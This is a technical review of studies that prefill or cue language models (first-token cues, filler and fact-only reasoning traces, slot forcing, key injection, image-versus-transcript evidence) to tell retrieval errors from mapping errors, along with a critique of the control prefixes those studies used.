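People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests an equivalent for language models called First-Token Cueing, which supplies the first token of the correct answer. The paper covers 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. These models answer without a thinking section, so the prefix goes at the start of the answer.

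For a question $q$, let $x_q$ be everything up to the point where the answer begins, and let $t_1^*, \dots, t_L^*$ be the tokens into which the model's own tokenizer splits the correct answer. The model $M_\theta$ continues greedily from the first of them:

$$\tilde{y} = \text{Greedy}(M_\theta,\ x_q \oplus t_1^*) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = t_1^* \oplus \tilde{y}$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $\hat{a}$ is the answer that another language model grades. If the correct answer has only one token, the prefix is the whole answer. Sok and colleagues therefore base their main results on answers of two or more tokens, which leaves out about a tenth of the English questions.

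They chose the first token because the models' uncertainty is highest there. In Llama-3.1 8B, the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) peaks at the first token of the answer and then drops sharply. Entropy at that token also separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer.

On three sets of English trivia and search questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and between 40 and 49% for 13 of the 16 models. Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong, and the cue corrected 46% of those. Although the cue was correct, it also made 5.5% of the model's right answers wrong.

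With greedy decoding, a plain rerun should correct no errors. As a rough check, in about 7% of errors the model had already picked the right first token, so adding the cue amounted to a plain rerun. Of these errors, 5.5% still counted as corrected, presumably because of noise from grading and small numerical differences between runs. When the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, the cue corrected 66% of errors.

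Other prefixes did not help. For Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points (these figures include one-token answers):

| Prefix | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first token | +13.0 | +20.8 | +12.7 |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Plausible wrong first token | −14.6 | −8.0 | −8.3 |
| Random token | −24.1 | −12.9 | −15.6 |

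The plausible wrong token is the model's most probable candidate that does not match the correct answer. Its row covers only the questions where the model had such a candidate.

None of these is a fully matched control. The generic sentence is neutral but much longer than one token. A single wrong token has the right length but pushes the model towards a wrong answer, so subtracting its result would overstate the effect of the correct token. A neutral one-token prefix seems hard to find, since nearly every token begins some answer.

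The result also depends on how the supplied text is split into tokens. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points when Sok and colleagues supplied only the first character of the answer as its own token. For example, given "G" where the answer was George Carlin, the model wrote Gore Vidal. The usual first token of "George" is longer than one letter, and a lone "G" led the model towards names that its tokenizer splits after the first letter.

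### Knowing the answer or guessing it from the cue

Supplying the start of an answer gives away part of it. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can still guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". How much the cue gives away depends on the language. Sok and colleagues found gains in all seven languages they tried, but the gains in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, were among the smallest.

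To see how much the cue added to what the models could do on their own, they took the first tokens that nucleus sampling would keep for each model at a threshold of 95%. They had the model complete an answer from each of these candidates and counted the question as recoverable if any completion was right. Then they split the errors by whether the candidates included the correct first token.

| Model | Right start among its candidates | Errors | Corrected by the cue | Corrected by the best candidate |
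|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | yes | 2,004 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | no | 2,624 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | yes | 1,265 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | no | 1,793 | 44.6% | 22.6% |

When the model had proposed the right start, the cue mostly selected an answer that the model could have reached from its own candidates. The cue also recovered many answers that no choice among the candidates would have reached, in cases where the model had not proposed the right start. (The last column is not zero in the rows for these cases because questions often accept several names for the same thing.) These cases are harder to interpret because the model may have stored the answer without ranking its start highly, or it may not have stored it and used the hint.

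Sok and colleagues offer one argument that the model is not purely guessing. If the cue worked by giving the answer away, it should help most when its token begins only one answer in the dataset. In the second group, the cue's advantage over the best candidate was about 8 points for such tokens, but 10 to 16 points for tokens that begin 2 to 20 answers. It nearly vanished for tokens that begin more than 20. The argument is only suggestive, because the number of answers in the dataset that start with a token is a poor guide to how many of them are plausible for a given question.

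They also compared the cue with sampled reasoning, in which each model attempted each question 16 times without any cue (pass@16). For Llama-3.1 8B, sampled reasoning solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. For the 70B model, it solved 62% and 47%. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that sampled reasoning could solve and 27–34% of the rest.

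The overlap does not show that the model had stored the answers. A model that guesses right one time in twenty has a pass@16 of 56%, and when a question has few plausible answers, both a lucky guess and a first-token hint are more likely to produce the right one. When Calderon and colleagues test whether a fact is encoded, they turn thinking off to keep out inference and educated guesses, and they require most of the samples to be right. Sok and colleagues incorrectly describe this criterion as pass@16.

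### The crossed-cue control

A better test of guessing compares the right token with an equally informative wrong one. Sok and colleagues built it as follows for four models:

1. They took questions for which the right start was not among the model's candidates, since these are the cases where the cue is most likely to work as a mere hint.
2. They paired questions from the same dataset whose answers are of the same broad type, such as person, location or date. Neither question's first token could begin any accepted answer to the other.
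3. They chose the pairs so that, before any cue, the model gave the right and the wrong token similar probabilities. The main results keep only questions where one was at most about 2.7 times as probable as the other.
4. They ran each question twice, once with its own first token and once with its partner's, and recorded whether the answer changed and how confidently the model continued.

For instance, the question about the 1900 Olympics (Paris) might be paired with one about the 1908 Olympics (London). "P" is then the right cue for the first question and the wrong cue for the second, and "L" is the reverse. Some tokens have a predictable continuation whatever the question, as when a model confidently follows "Leon" with "ardo". These effects cancel out because each token serves once as the right cue and once as the wrong one.

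Confidence here means low average entropy over the continuation. If the cue were only a hint, a model should complete "L" to London as confidently as "P" to Paris, and the right cue would produce the more confident continuation half the time.

| Model | Questions | Answer changed by right cue | Answer changed by wrong cue | Right cue continued more confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
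| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The two columns on changed answers show that the wrong cue changed slightly more answers than the right one, mostly to another answer of the right type. A change of answer after a prefix is therefore weak evidence that the prefix supplied what was missing, because it may only show that the model was unsure.

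The preference in the last column is modest, but it is far too large to be chance with this many questions, so it is evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model always favours the right start when it has stored the answer and picks at random when it has not. A rate of 66.7% would then mean that it had stored about a third of the answers, and 60% would mean a fifth. The true share could be higher if the model sometimes favours the wrong start despite having stored the answer. On the same assumption, half of the questions on which Llama-3.1 8B favoured the right start would be correct guesses. The result therefore supports a claim about the questions as a group but is almost useless for deciding whether a particular error is a retrieval error.

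A model might also favour the right start because of partial knowledge. Someone who knows only that the 1900 Olympics were in France will prefer "P" to "L". Sok and colleagues matched answers by seven broad types, one of which is "thing". A language model assigned the types without human checking. When they used finer types, such as city or country, the share of pairs in which Llama-3.1 8B favoured the right cues fell from 72% to 69%. (This share is higher than the one in the table because it adds up confidence over both questions in a pair.) So the type of answer explains little of the preference, but even when answers are matched by a type such as "city", the model may know only the country.

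Recognising the right start is also easier than finding it. In another experiment, Llama-3.1 8B completed an answer from each of 36 possible first characters, and one answer was chosen using the model's own probabilities. The 36 answers included a correct one for 64% of questions, but accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, less than with an ordinary search over several likely answers at once. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued the right one more confidently than the median alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than its own choice only 40% of the time. This looks like a retrieval problem in which the right answer is stored and raises the model's confidence, but a wrong answer often raises it more.

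### Filler in place of the trace

A thinking section can also help a model recall a fact, even if the question has no steps to reason through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" (They worked at Google, which may explain how they could write into the thinking of a hosted model.)

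Reasoning may improve accuracy because the extra tokens, whatever they mean, let the model do more computation before it answers. Each later token can use the results of earlier passes through the model. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer. To test it, they replaced the model's trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the original length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

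Compared with no reasoning, filler in a thinking section adds length and also puts the model into the mode in which it may have had more training. A further condition therefore used the same phrase only once, so that it differed from the repeated phrase only in length. The model did consistently worse with the single phrase.

In one example, the model had to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Long filler also led to 2018, while the single phrase led to a wrong year. Because the model was sampling its answers, one question is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a trace can help without containing useful information.

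On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, after which results declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Filler did not match the model's real traces at any length on a measure that gives most weight to success over many attempts.

For single attempts, though, the model scored almost as well with filler as with its own traces. It scored 26% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55% on EntityQuestions with filler, compared with about 28% and 57% with its own traces, in figures that leave out a few questions. The content of the traces therefore added little. An experimenter who puts a long fact into an otherwise empty thinking section and compares the result with no prefix could mistake an effect of the text's length for an effect of the fact.

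Whether filler helps depends heavily on the model and the task. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots or number sequences between the question and the answer, which raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Scrambled numbers and letters helped less than ordered ones, and a large Qwen 3 model gained nothing from filler on these addition questions. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models without reasoning across a range of benchmarks and found practically no effect of filler at any length, although repeating the question helped some models a little. Each experiment therefore needs its own check for the computational buffer effect, because Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain doesn't predict how large the effect will be elsewhere.

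### Recalled facts in place of the trace

Gekhman and colleagues read the traces for simple questions and found few derivations but many related facts. Their second explanation is factual priming, in which recalling facts on a topic makes the answer easier to retrieve. To test it, they needed the facts without the answer or the rest of the trace.

The researchers had a language model extract the facts from each trace and remove any that only repeated the question. They then removed statements that linked the question to its correct answer or to the answer the tested model had given, if that was different. The correct answer could still appear in an unrelated statement. In a stricter version, they removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer.

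The model then answered either with the list of facts in place of its trace or with reasoning off and the list in the prompt. The controls used meaningless text of similar length, which was "Let me think." in the thinking section and a repeated sentence in the prompt saying that the context contained no factual information. The model did considerably better with the facts than with the meaningless text in both places. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with the list in the thinking section as with the full trace, which was far longer. The stricter filter weakened the effect but did not remove it, so leaked answers cannot fully explain it.

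Their main example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings in order in its trace. The model correctly answered Birendra when given the first nine names from that list, but named the seventh king when given the control text. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes the first nine kings as a semantic warm-up for the tenth.

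That is one possible explanation, but the list also rules out nine wrong answers, including the one the model gave under the control. It also gives the starting point of the numbering, which may be the hard part of the question. If the list helps in these ways, it is closer to a partial derivation than to priming. A control with meaningless text cannot distinguish priming from partial derivation, because the text differs from the facts in every respect except length. A more informative control would be an equally long list of true facts on the same topic that do not narrow down the answer, such as facts about Nepal's geography.

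Facts that a model generates for itself can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without, and fitted a line with a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the rates are based on as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis would flatten the line even if false facts had no effect. Replacing one true fact in a trace with a false one, as Lanham and colleagues did with reasoning steps, would be a more direct test.

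It is also unclear how much a model has to write down to recall a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three open-weight models to leave the thinking section empty, which lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by 6.9 points on average. They then trained one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by rewarding right answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose by 9.9 points, but its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average. In many of the newly correct cases, the trained model stated the right answer earlier without writing a richer chain of associations.

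### From answers to premises

Together, these experiments suggest that, at least in large models, a wrong answer to a factual question does not usually mean the model lacks the knowledge. They give only a rough idea of how many errors are retrieval errors. The 46% recovery rate after a first-token cue includes lucky guesses, and the crossed-cue control shows that knowledge contributes to recovery but not how much.

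Researchers could measure the guesses by running Sok and colleagues' cue on facts that a model has not encoded, according to Calderon and colleagues' test. If the cue still corrected 20% of those errors, a similar share of its successes on other facts would probably be guesses. Both studies used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so the experiment would not require access to other models.

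All the tests also use questions whose answer is the fact to be retrieved. In the London problem, the fact is a premise that the question doesn't ask for. A model that can correctly answer when British clocks change may still leave clock changes out of its reasoning when asked for the time in London. A cue for such a fact, perhaps the words "In March", would have to go in the middle of the reasoning. It would test whether the model can produce the date of the change once it has started on the subject. Sok and colleagues suggest placing a similar cue at the first token of each factual claim in a long answer.

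The model might still go wrong after retrieval. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 questions that require adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the answer was wrong, they could usually read both numbers from the model's internal values, but not their sum. In those cases, a prefix stating both atomic numbers would supply facts the model had already retrieved.

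## Supplying what was retrieved to test for mapping errors

An experimenter can test for mapping errors by supplying what the model should have retrieved and counting the answers that stay wrong. For example, if a prefix includes the fact that American and British clocks change on different dates, and the model still gets the time in London wrong, the error must have arisen after retrieval.

Counting the answers that stay wrong can overstate how common mapping errors are, because some stay wrong for other reasons, such as an addition mistake. The count can also miss mapping errors if the supplied text does part of the mapping, as "The gap is four hours this week" would.

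Supplying the correct information sometimes leaves few errors. *Theory of Space* (2026) tests models that explore an environment and then answer questions about where things are. When the models received a correct map before the questions, their accuracy rose to about 95%, so their errors came mostly from building the map rather than using it.

The balance between retrieval and mapping errors can also differ between tasks. DeepSeek V3's addition errors mostly came after it had retrieved both numbers. But on a task that involved looking up capital cities, Brauer and colleagues could read the needed fact from the model's internal values 10 points less often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For Kimi K2, another large model, the difference was 16 points. Some of the errors on the capital cities task were therefore probably retrieval errors.

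A literature search found no study that prefills reasoning traces to separate retrieval from mapping under those names. Several studies make much the same distinction using other terms, such as binding, application and use. Some add helpful information to the prompt, while others add it to the answer, the reasoning trace or the model's internal values.

### Analogies with a better first pair

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying mapping in the cognitive science sense. They had three open-weight models complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The model must infer from the first pair that the relation is authorship, then apply it to *1984*.

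The study includes only analogies for which the model could complete both direct prompts, such as "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", so missing knowledge cannot explain a wrong answer. It also excludes analogies that the model could complete without the first pair, since "1984 is to" might lead to Orwell by itself. Because the model answers correctly when the prompt names both the relation and the right book, its errors on the analogies must come from failing either to extract the relation from the first pair or to apply it to the second book.

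To separate these, Lee and colleagues first changed the prompts for failed analogies about authors, composers and official languages. They replaced the first pair in each with one from an analogy of the same kind that the model had completed correctly. For example, *The Sign of Four* and Arthur Conan Doyle might replace *Persuasion* and Jane Austen. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the model's internal values at the second name (Conan Doyle) to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

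| Share of errors corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among the errors that remained | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By the two steps together | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble applying a relation as well as finding it. They contrast this with people, who have little trouble with mapping once they find the relation or someone points it out.

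Errors that persist with a new first pair are good candidates for mapping errors, because the model has already used that pair successfully. But they may have other causes. The new pair doesn't state the relation, so a model that extracted authorship from it in one analogy may fail to do so in another. Petersen and colleagues also list processes besides retrieval and mapping, such as re-representing the two sides so that they match better, and errors in those processes could also persist.

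The experiment lacks a control for either step. Greedy decoding rules out a correct answer from resampling alone, but supplying a different pair might still change the answer when two answers are nearly tied. Supplying pairs from other failed analogies would show how often that happens. For the patching, Lee and colleagues tried copying from every layer to every layer and reported the combination with the largest gain. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations, and part of the largest gain is probably due to chance. The inflation is limited because one combination had to serve all the cases. Patching in values from an unrelated word would show how many answers change after any disturbance at "as". Between 38% and 50% of the errors remained after both steps, and the study does not explain them.

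### From the passage to the stated preference

An experimenter can also supply the same material in forms that leave the model less and less to infer. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) did this with assistants that remember what users tell them. In one example, a user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing outdoors in spring, and later asks the assistant to plan a spring outing. The assistant may recall the pollen allergy when asked directly, but still suggest a picnic among the blossoms.

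Sixteen systems took two tests for each of 1,000 preferences. One test asked about the preference directly, and the other set a task where the preference should matter but didn't mention it. A language model judged whether the reply to the task took account of the preference better than a reply written without any memory of the user. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

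To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which a memory system called Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, recalled a preference but did not act on it. They put help into the prompt in two steps:

1. They added the original passage of conversation. If the reply now took account of the preference, they counted a retrieval failure, since the memory system had not brought up the passage for this task.
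2. If that did not help, they added the preference as a bare statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the reply now took account of it, they counted a comprehension failure. If not, they counted an application failure.

| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
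| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The application failures look like mapping errors, since the model had the preference in plain words and did not connect it to the task. The comprehension failures are harder to classify. When a user has mentioned an allergy in passing, the model has to notice it among other details, which is arguably part of retrieval. But when the user has said outright that pollen gives them hay fever every spring, there is hardly anything to comprehend, yet 35% of those cases were counted as comprehension failures.

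A likely reason is that the bare statement both clarifies the passage and singles out one detail of a conversation as the one that matters, which is a strong hint to use it. In many of the "comprehension" cases, the model may have understood the passage but failed to connect it to the outing. Those cases would be mapping errors that the hint corrected. Depending on how many there are, mapping errors could make up between 16% and 69% of the 722 cases.

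The retrieval share is uncertain for a different reason. The main analysis has neither a plain rerun nor a run with an irrelevant passage. Feng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduces variation between runs, but hosted models and the judge can still vary slightly. If a plain rerun reversed the verdict in 10% of the cases, about 10 of the 30.7 percentage points would be due to chance. The order of the steps also matters. A case that passes with the passage but would fail with the bare statement counts as retrieval only because the passage came first.

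The shares also depend on which mistakes a system records. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by collecting evidence from several documents. One of them keeps a register of which parts of the question it has settled. This system recovered more of the missing evidence, and reasoning errors then made up a larger share of its remaining failures than of a baseline system's failures. Part of this difference is an artefact of the register. When the system marks a part as settled too early, the register shows the decision, so the researchers can count it as a reasoning error. The baseline may make the same decision without recording it, and its error then counts as a missing passage.

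### The name of the missing field

A much smaller hint can leave more of the task to the model. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied models that help users find hotels, restaurants and trains. The model reads the conversation and writes a database query, such as "hotel; area: north; stars: 4". Each field, such as the area, is called a slot. A common error is to leave out something the user asked for.

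In their slot-forcing test, Dokme and Heck kept the query the model had written, appended only the name of a missing slot, and let the model fill in the value. The slot name is therefore added to the model's own output, which in these models has no thinking section before it. Unlike the first-token cue that Sok and colleagues used, a slot name contains no part of the answer, so the model has to find the value in the conversation, where the user may have mentioned more than one possible value.

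Before the test, Dokme and Heck sorted the omissions using two measurements. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, estimated whether the model represented the slot as active just before it wrote the query. They also measured whether the model would prefer the right value once it had the slot name. For a conversation $H$, a slot $s$ and the user's current value $v^*$, they computed the margin

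$$z = \log P(v^* \mid H, s) - \max_{v \neq v^*} \log P(v \mid H, s)$$

where the other values $v$ include anything the user had asked for earlier and since changed. This gave four groups:

- **Structure:** the probe puts the chance that the slot is active at 30% or less.
- **Binding:** the probe puts it at 70% or more, but the model prefers a wrong value.
- **Deployment:** the probe puts it at 70% or more and the model does not prefer a wrong value, yet the slot is missing from the query.
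- **Ambiguous:** the measurements do not settle the matter.

They counted an omission as repaired if the new query contained the slot with the right value.

| Group | Qwen, 7 billion parameters: omissions | Repaired | Llama, 8 billion parameters: omissions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
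| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |
| All | 687 | 61% | 365 | 19% |

The binding cases best match the definition of a mapping error. The model treats the area as relevant, and the conversation contains the right one, but the model attaches the wrong one, perhaps because the user first asked for the north and then for the centre. These cases make up only 6% of the Qwen model's omissions.

Counting mapping errors by behaviour gives a very different figure. After slot forcing, 265 of the 687 omissions (39%) were still unrepaired even though the model had the slot name. Only 33 of these came from the binding group, while 120 came from the structure group and 99 from the ambiguous group. Whether mapping errors are rare or common in this model therefore depends on whether the experimenter uses the internal measurements or the model's behaviour after slot forcing.

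The low repair rate for binding cases also follows partly from how the group is defined. Dokme and Heck put a case in this group when the model prefers a wrong value given the slot name. Slot forcing then gives the model the slot name and checks which value it writes. They acknowledge this overlap and say the groups predict the effect of the help, but they don't claim that each group has its own mechanism.

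The same problem affects the main comparison. In all six models tested, slot forcing repaired deployment cases more often than structure cases, by 36 to 81 percentage points. But deployment cases must pass the check on the value, while structure cases are identified by the probe alone. The structure group may therefore include many cases in which the model also prefers a wrong value. Splitting that group by the margin $z$ would show how much of the difference the probe's reading explains.

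Dokme and Heck report no control prefix for slot forcing. The model seems unlikely to repair a query by luck, since it has to produce the exact value, but slot forcing both supplies the slot name and makes the model continue a query it had already finished. A control that appended only the separator between fields would show how often the model adds the missing slot just because it has to write more.

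They did use controls in a separate test of outdated values. They collected queries in which the model had written a value that the user had since changed, then intervened on the model's internal state by blocking its attention to the place where the user first mentioned that value. This corrected 17 of 28 such errors in the Qwen model, compared with 3 of 28 when they blocked either an unrelated value or random text. In the Llama model, it corrected 47 of 121, compared with 9 and 8 for the same controls. Blocking the current value instead spoiled 90% of the Qwen model's correct decisions. This is stronger evidence of mapping errors than slot forcing provides, because it also identifies interference from the old value as a cause. The test covers few errors, though, since the Qwen model made only 29 of them in 6,000 simulated conversations.

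### The right key and the wrong value

Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, supplied help in the middle of the reasoning trace. They gave models a long table that paired numeric keys with random strings. In direct lookup, the prompt gave the key and asked for its value. In the harder version, the prompt gave a maths problem whose solution was the key. Models did much worse on the harder version, even though they usually solved the problem.

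To find out whether the models had lost track of the key, Whitecross and Rahimi ran an injection test:

1. For each model and length of table, they took 200 questions on which the model had solved the maths problem.
2. They had another language model find the point in the trace where the model first tried to look up the value.
3. They cut the trace there and inserted a short text that restated the key and opened the table entry exactly as it appears in the prompt, for example "2880,".
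4. They let the model continue. It only had to write the value that follows.

The results for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens were as follows:

| Model | Lookup after reasoning | With the injected key | Direct lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 40.7% | 80.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 61.1% |
| ProLong-8B | 7.7% | 22.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0% | 37.7% | 67.1% |
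| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 47.6% | 53.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.4% | 52.5% | 72.9% |

Even with the right key and the start of the entry in its trace, Llama-3.1-8B found the value only half as often as in direct lookup. With prompts of 64,000 tokens or more, it found the value 7.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% in direct lookup.

The injection probably helped less than the first two columns suggest, because the columns cover different questions. The figures with the injected key include only questions where the model had solved the maths problem, while the figures without it include all questions. If Llama-3.1-8B had solved 80% of the problems, its unaided rate on those would be about 34%, and the gain would be 7 points instead of 14.

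Whitecross and Rahimi interpret the remaining failures as copying errors, in which the model has identified what to look up but cannot reproduce it faithfully. They suggest that the text a model generates while reasoning distracts it from the table. The failures are not mapping errors, because a random string has no meaning to connect to the question and the injected text has already matched the key to its entry.

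The paper's example fits a slightly different explanation. Qwen3-8B correctly worked out the key 2880, whose value is oWIO76jOH4, but wrote aNdVypRo8F both before and after the injection. The two strings differ at every position, so this looks more like a failure to find the entry, which would be a retrieval error within the prompt, than a copying mistake. Comparing the wrong values with the right ones character by character would show which kind of error is more common.

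This test also lacks a control, which could be to inject the same text into direct lookups. The injected text interrupts the model's own wording and might lower its accuracy, so the 40.7% could understate what the model can do with the right key. Reasoning length doesn't fully explain the drop either. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens on the harder version than in direct lookup, and its accuracy still fell by almost half. But it attempted a lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the problem, so many of its errors may come from never consulting the table.

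Whitecross and Rahimi then trained models to open a marked passage whenever they need something from the prompt. Inside it, the software allows only tokens that continue some text already in the context. This raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B from 23.0% to 97.6% on short tables. The result shows that the problem can be fixed, but it doesn't distinguish errors in copying from errors in finding. Once the model has opened the right entry, the restriction forces the right value in either case.

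### Evidence that a model can read but not use

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a similar test can present evidence in either form. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) showed models an image of the text needed to answer a question and had them answer either from the image or from their own transcript of it. Shi counted the evidence as recognised if the correct answer appeared in a second transcript that the model made separately.

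Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the evidence for 84% of the questions. On these, it answered 66.4% correctly from its own transcript but only 55.7% from the image. Shi calls this difference the read–use gap. The model's wrong answers from the image were usually other names from the same text, such as Brazil instead of Germany. The newest models have little or no gap. GPT-6.1's was 3.6 points, within the margin of error, and Gemini 4 did slightly better from the image than from its transcript.

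Smaller models that think before answering showed no clear gap either, and their traces usually quoted the evidence. When Shi prefilled an empty thinking section, the gap opened to 11 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 13 points in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Shi then cut down each model's own trace in various ways and prefilled what was left. Accuracy on recognised questions was as follows:

| What the thinking section contained | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
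|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| The full trace | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Only the answer the trace had reached | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| As many other words from the quoted evidence | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The quoted evidence with the answer removed | 52.8% | 50.3% |

The fourth row is a matched control, with the same length and source evidence as the third. It rules out the possibility that any short text in the thinking section would help. But the successful prefix is the answer, so the result involves answer leakage, and a model that only repeated its thinking section would produce the same pattern.

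Shi's counterfactual prefill tests for this by filling the thinking section with only a name, either the correct answer or a wrong one from the same evidence. GLM-4.1V adopted the correct answer 90% of the time and the wrong one 23% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the figures were 94% and 37%. On questions the models had got wrong with their own full thinking, GLM-4.1V gave the correct answer 69% of the time when it was in the prefix and 18% of the time after an empty thinking section. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so 81% and 19% of the time.

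The models were therefore not just repeating the prefix. Shi concludes that they check the words against the image and can recognise an answer they fail to produce. This resembles the crossed-cue result for first tokens and has the same limits. The wrong name did lower accuracy, from about 52% to 40% in GLM-4.1V and to 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A model can also reject a wrong name without looking at the evidence if the name is of the wrong type, such as an actress when the question asks for a country. Prior knowledge may help a little too, since the non-thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B could answer about a fifth of such questions with no evidence.

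The same kind of comparison can show whether later errors depend on an earlier one. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) takes answers in which a model states a wrong fact and then builds on it. It cuts each answer off at the wrong fact, substitutes either the right fact or a different wrong one, and lets the model continue. If the later claims are wrong even after the right fact, the first error cannot fully explain them.

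Shi's transcripts are more useful than the single names for separating retrieval from mapping. A model writes its transcript without seeing the question, so the transcript supplies the evidence but the model still has to pick out the answer. Answering from the transcript with an empty thinking section recovered 71% of the benefit of thinking in GLM-4.1V and 65% in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so most of what thinking contributed was putting the evidence into words. The questions a model still gets wrong with the transcript give a better estimate of mapping errors. Qwen3-VL-8B got about a third of the recognised questions wrong this way, although Shi's scoring required the exact wording of the reference answer and so probably rejected some good answers.

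The errors that the transcript corrects are harder to classify. Judged by the text, they are retrieval errors, because the model had not written the evidence down. But Shi also looked for the correct answer's words in the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B as it answered from the image, and they were as easy to find when the model was wrong as when it was right. By that measure, the model had retrieved the evidence but failed to use it, so these are mapping errors. Dokme and Heck's deployment cases are ambiguous in the same way, because the slot is active inside the model but missing from the query.

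## Control prefixes and the confounds they remove

A forced prefix that supplies a fact also lengthens the reasoning, sets a style for the model to continue in, adds particular words to its context, and sometimes reveals the answer. Any of these effects could correct a wrong answer, and a single control prefix rarely matches them all.

For the London question, the forced prefix might be "In March, American and British clocks change on different dates." Some possible controls are:

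| Control prefix | What it shares with the forced prefix |
|---|---|
| A dozen tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary | Length |
| "In rugby, tries and conversions are worth different numbers of points." | Length and the form of a stated fact |
| "different clocks March on American dates In change British and" | Length and words |
| "Before I answer this, I should read the question through carefully." | Length and the form of an opening thought |

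The shuffled sentence is a poor control for such a short prefix because a model can easily reconstruct the fact from the words. Shuffling makes more sense for traces of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### Extra tokens

Extra tokens can help even when they say nothing, as the filler in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment did.

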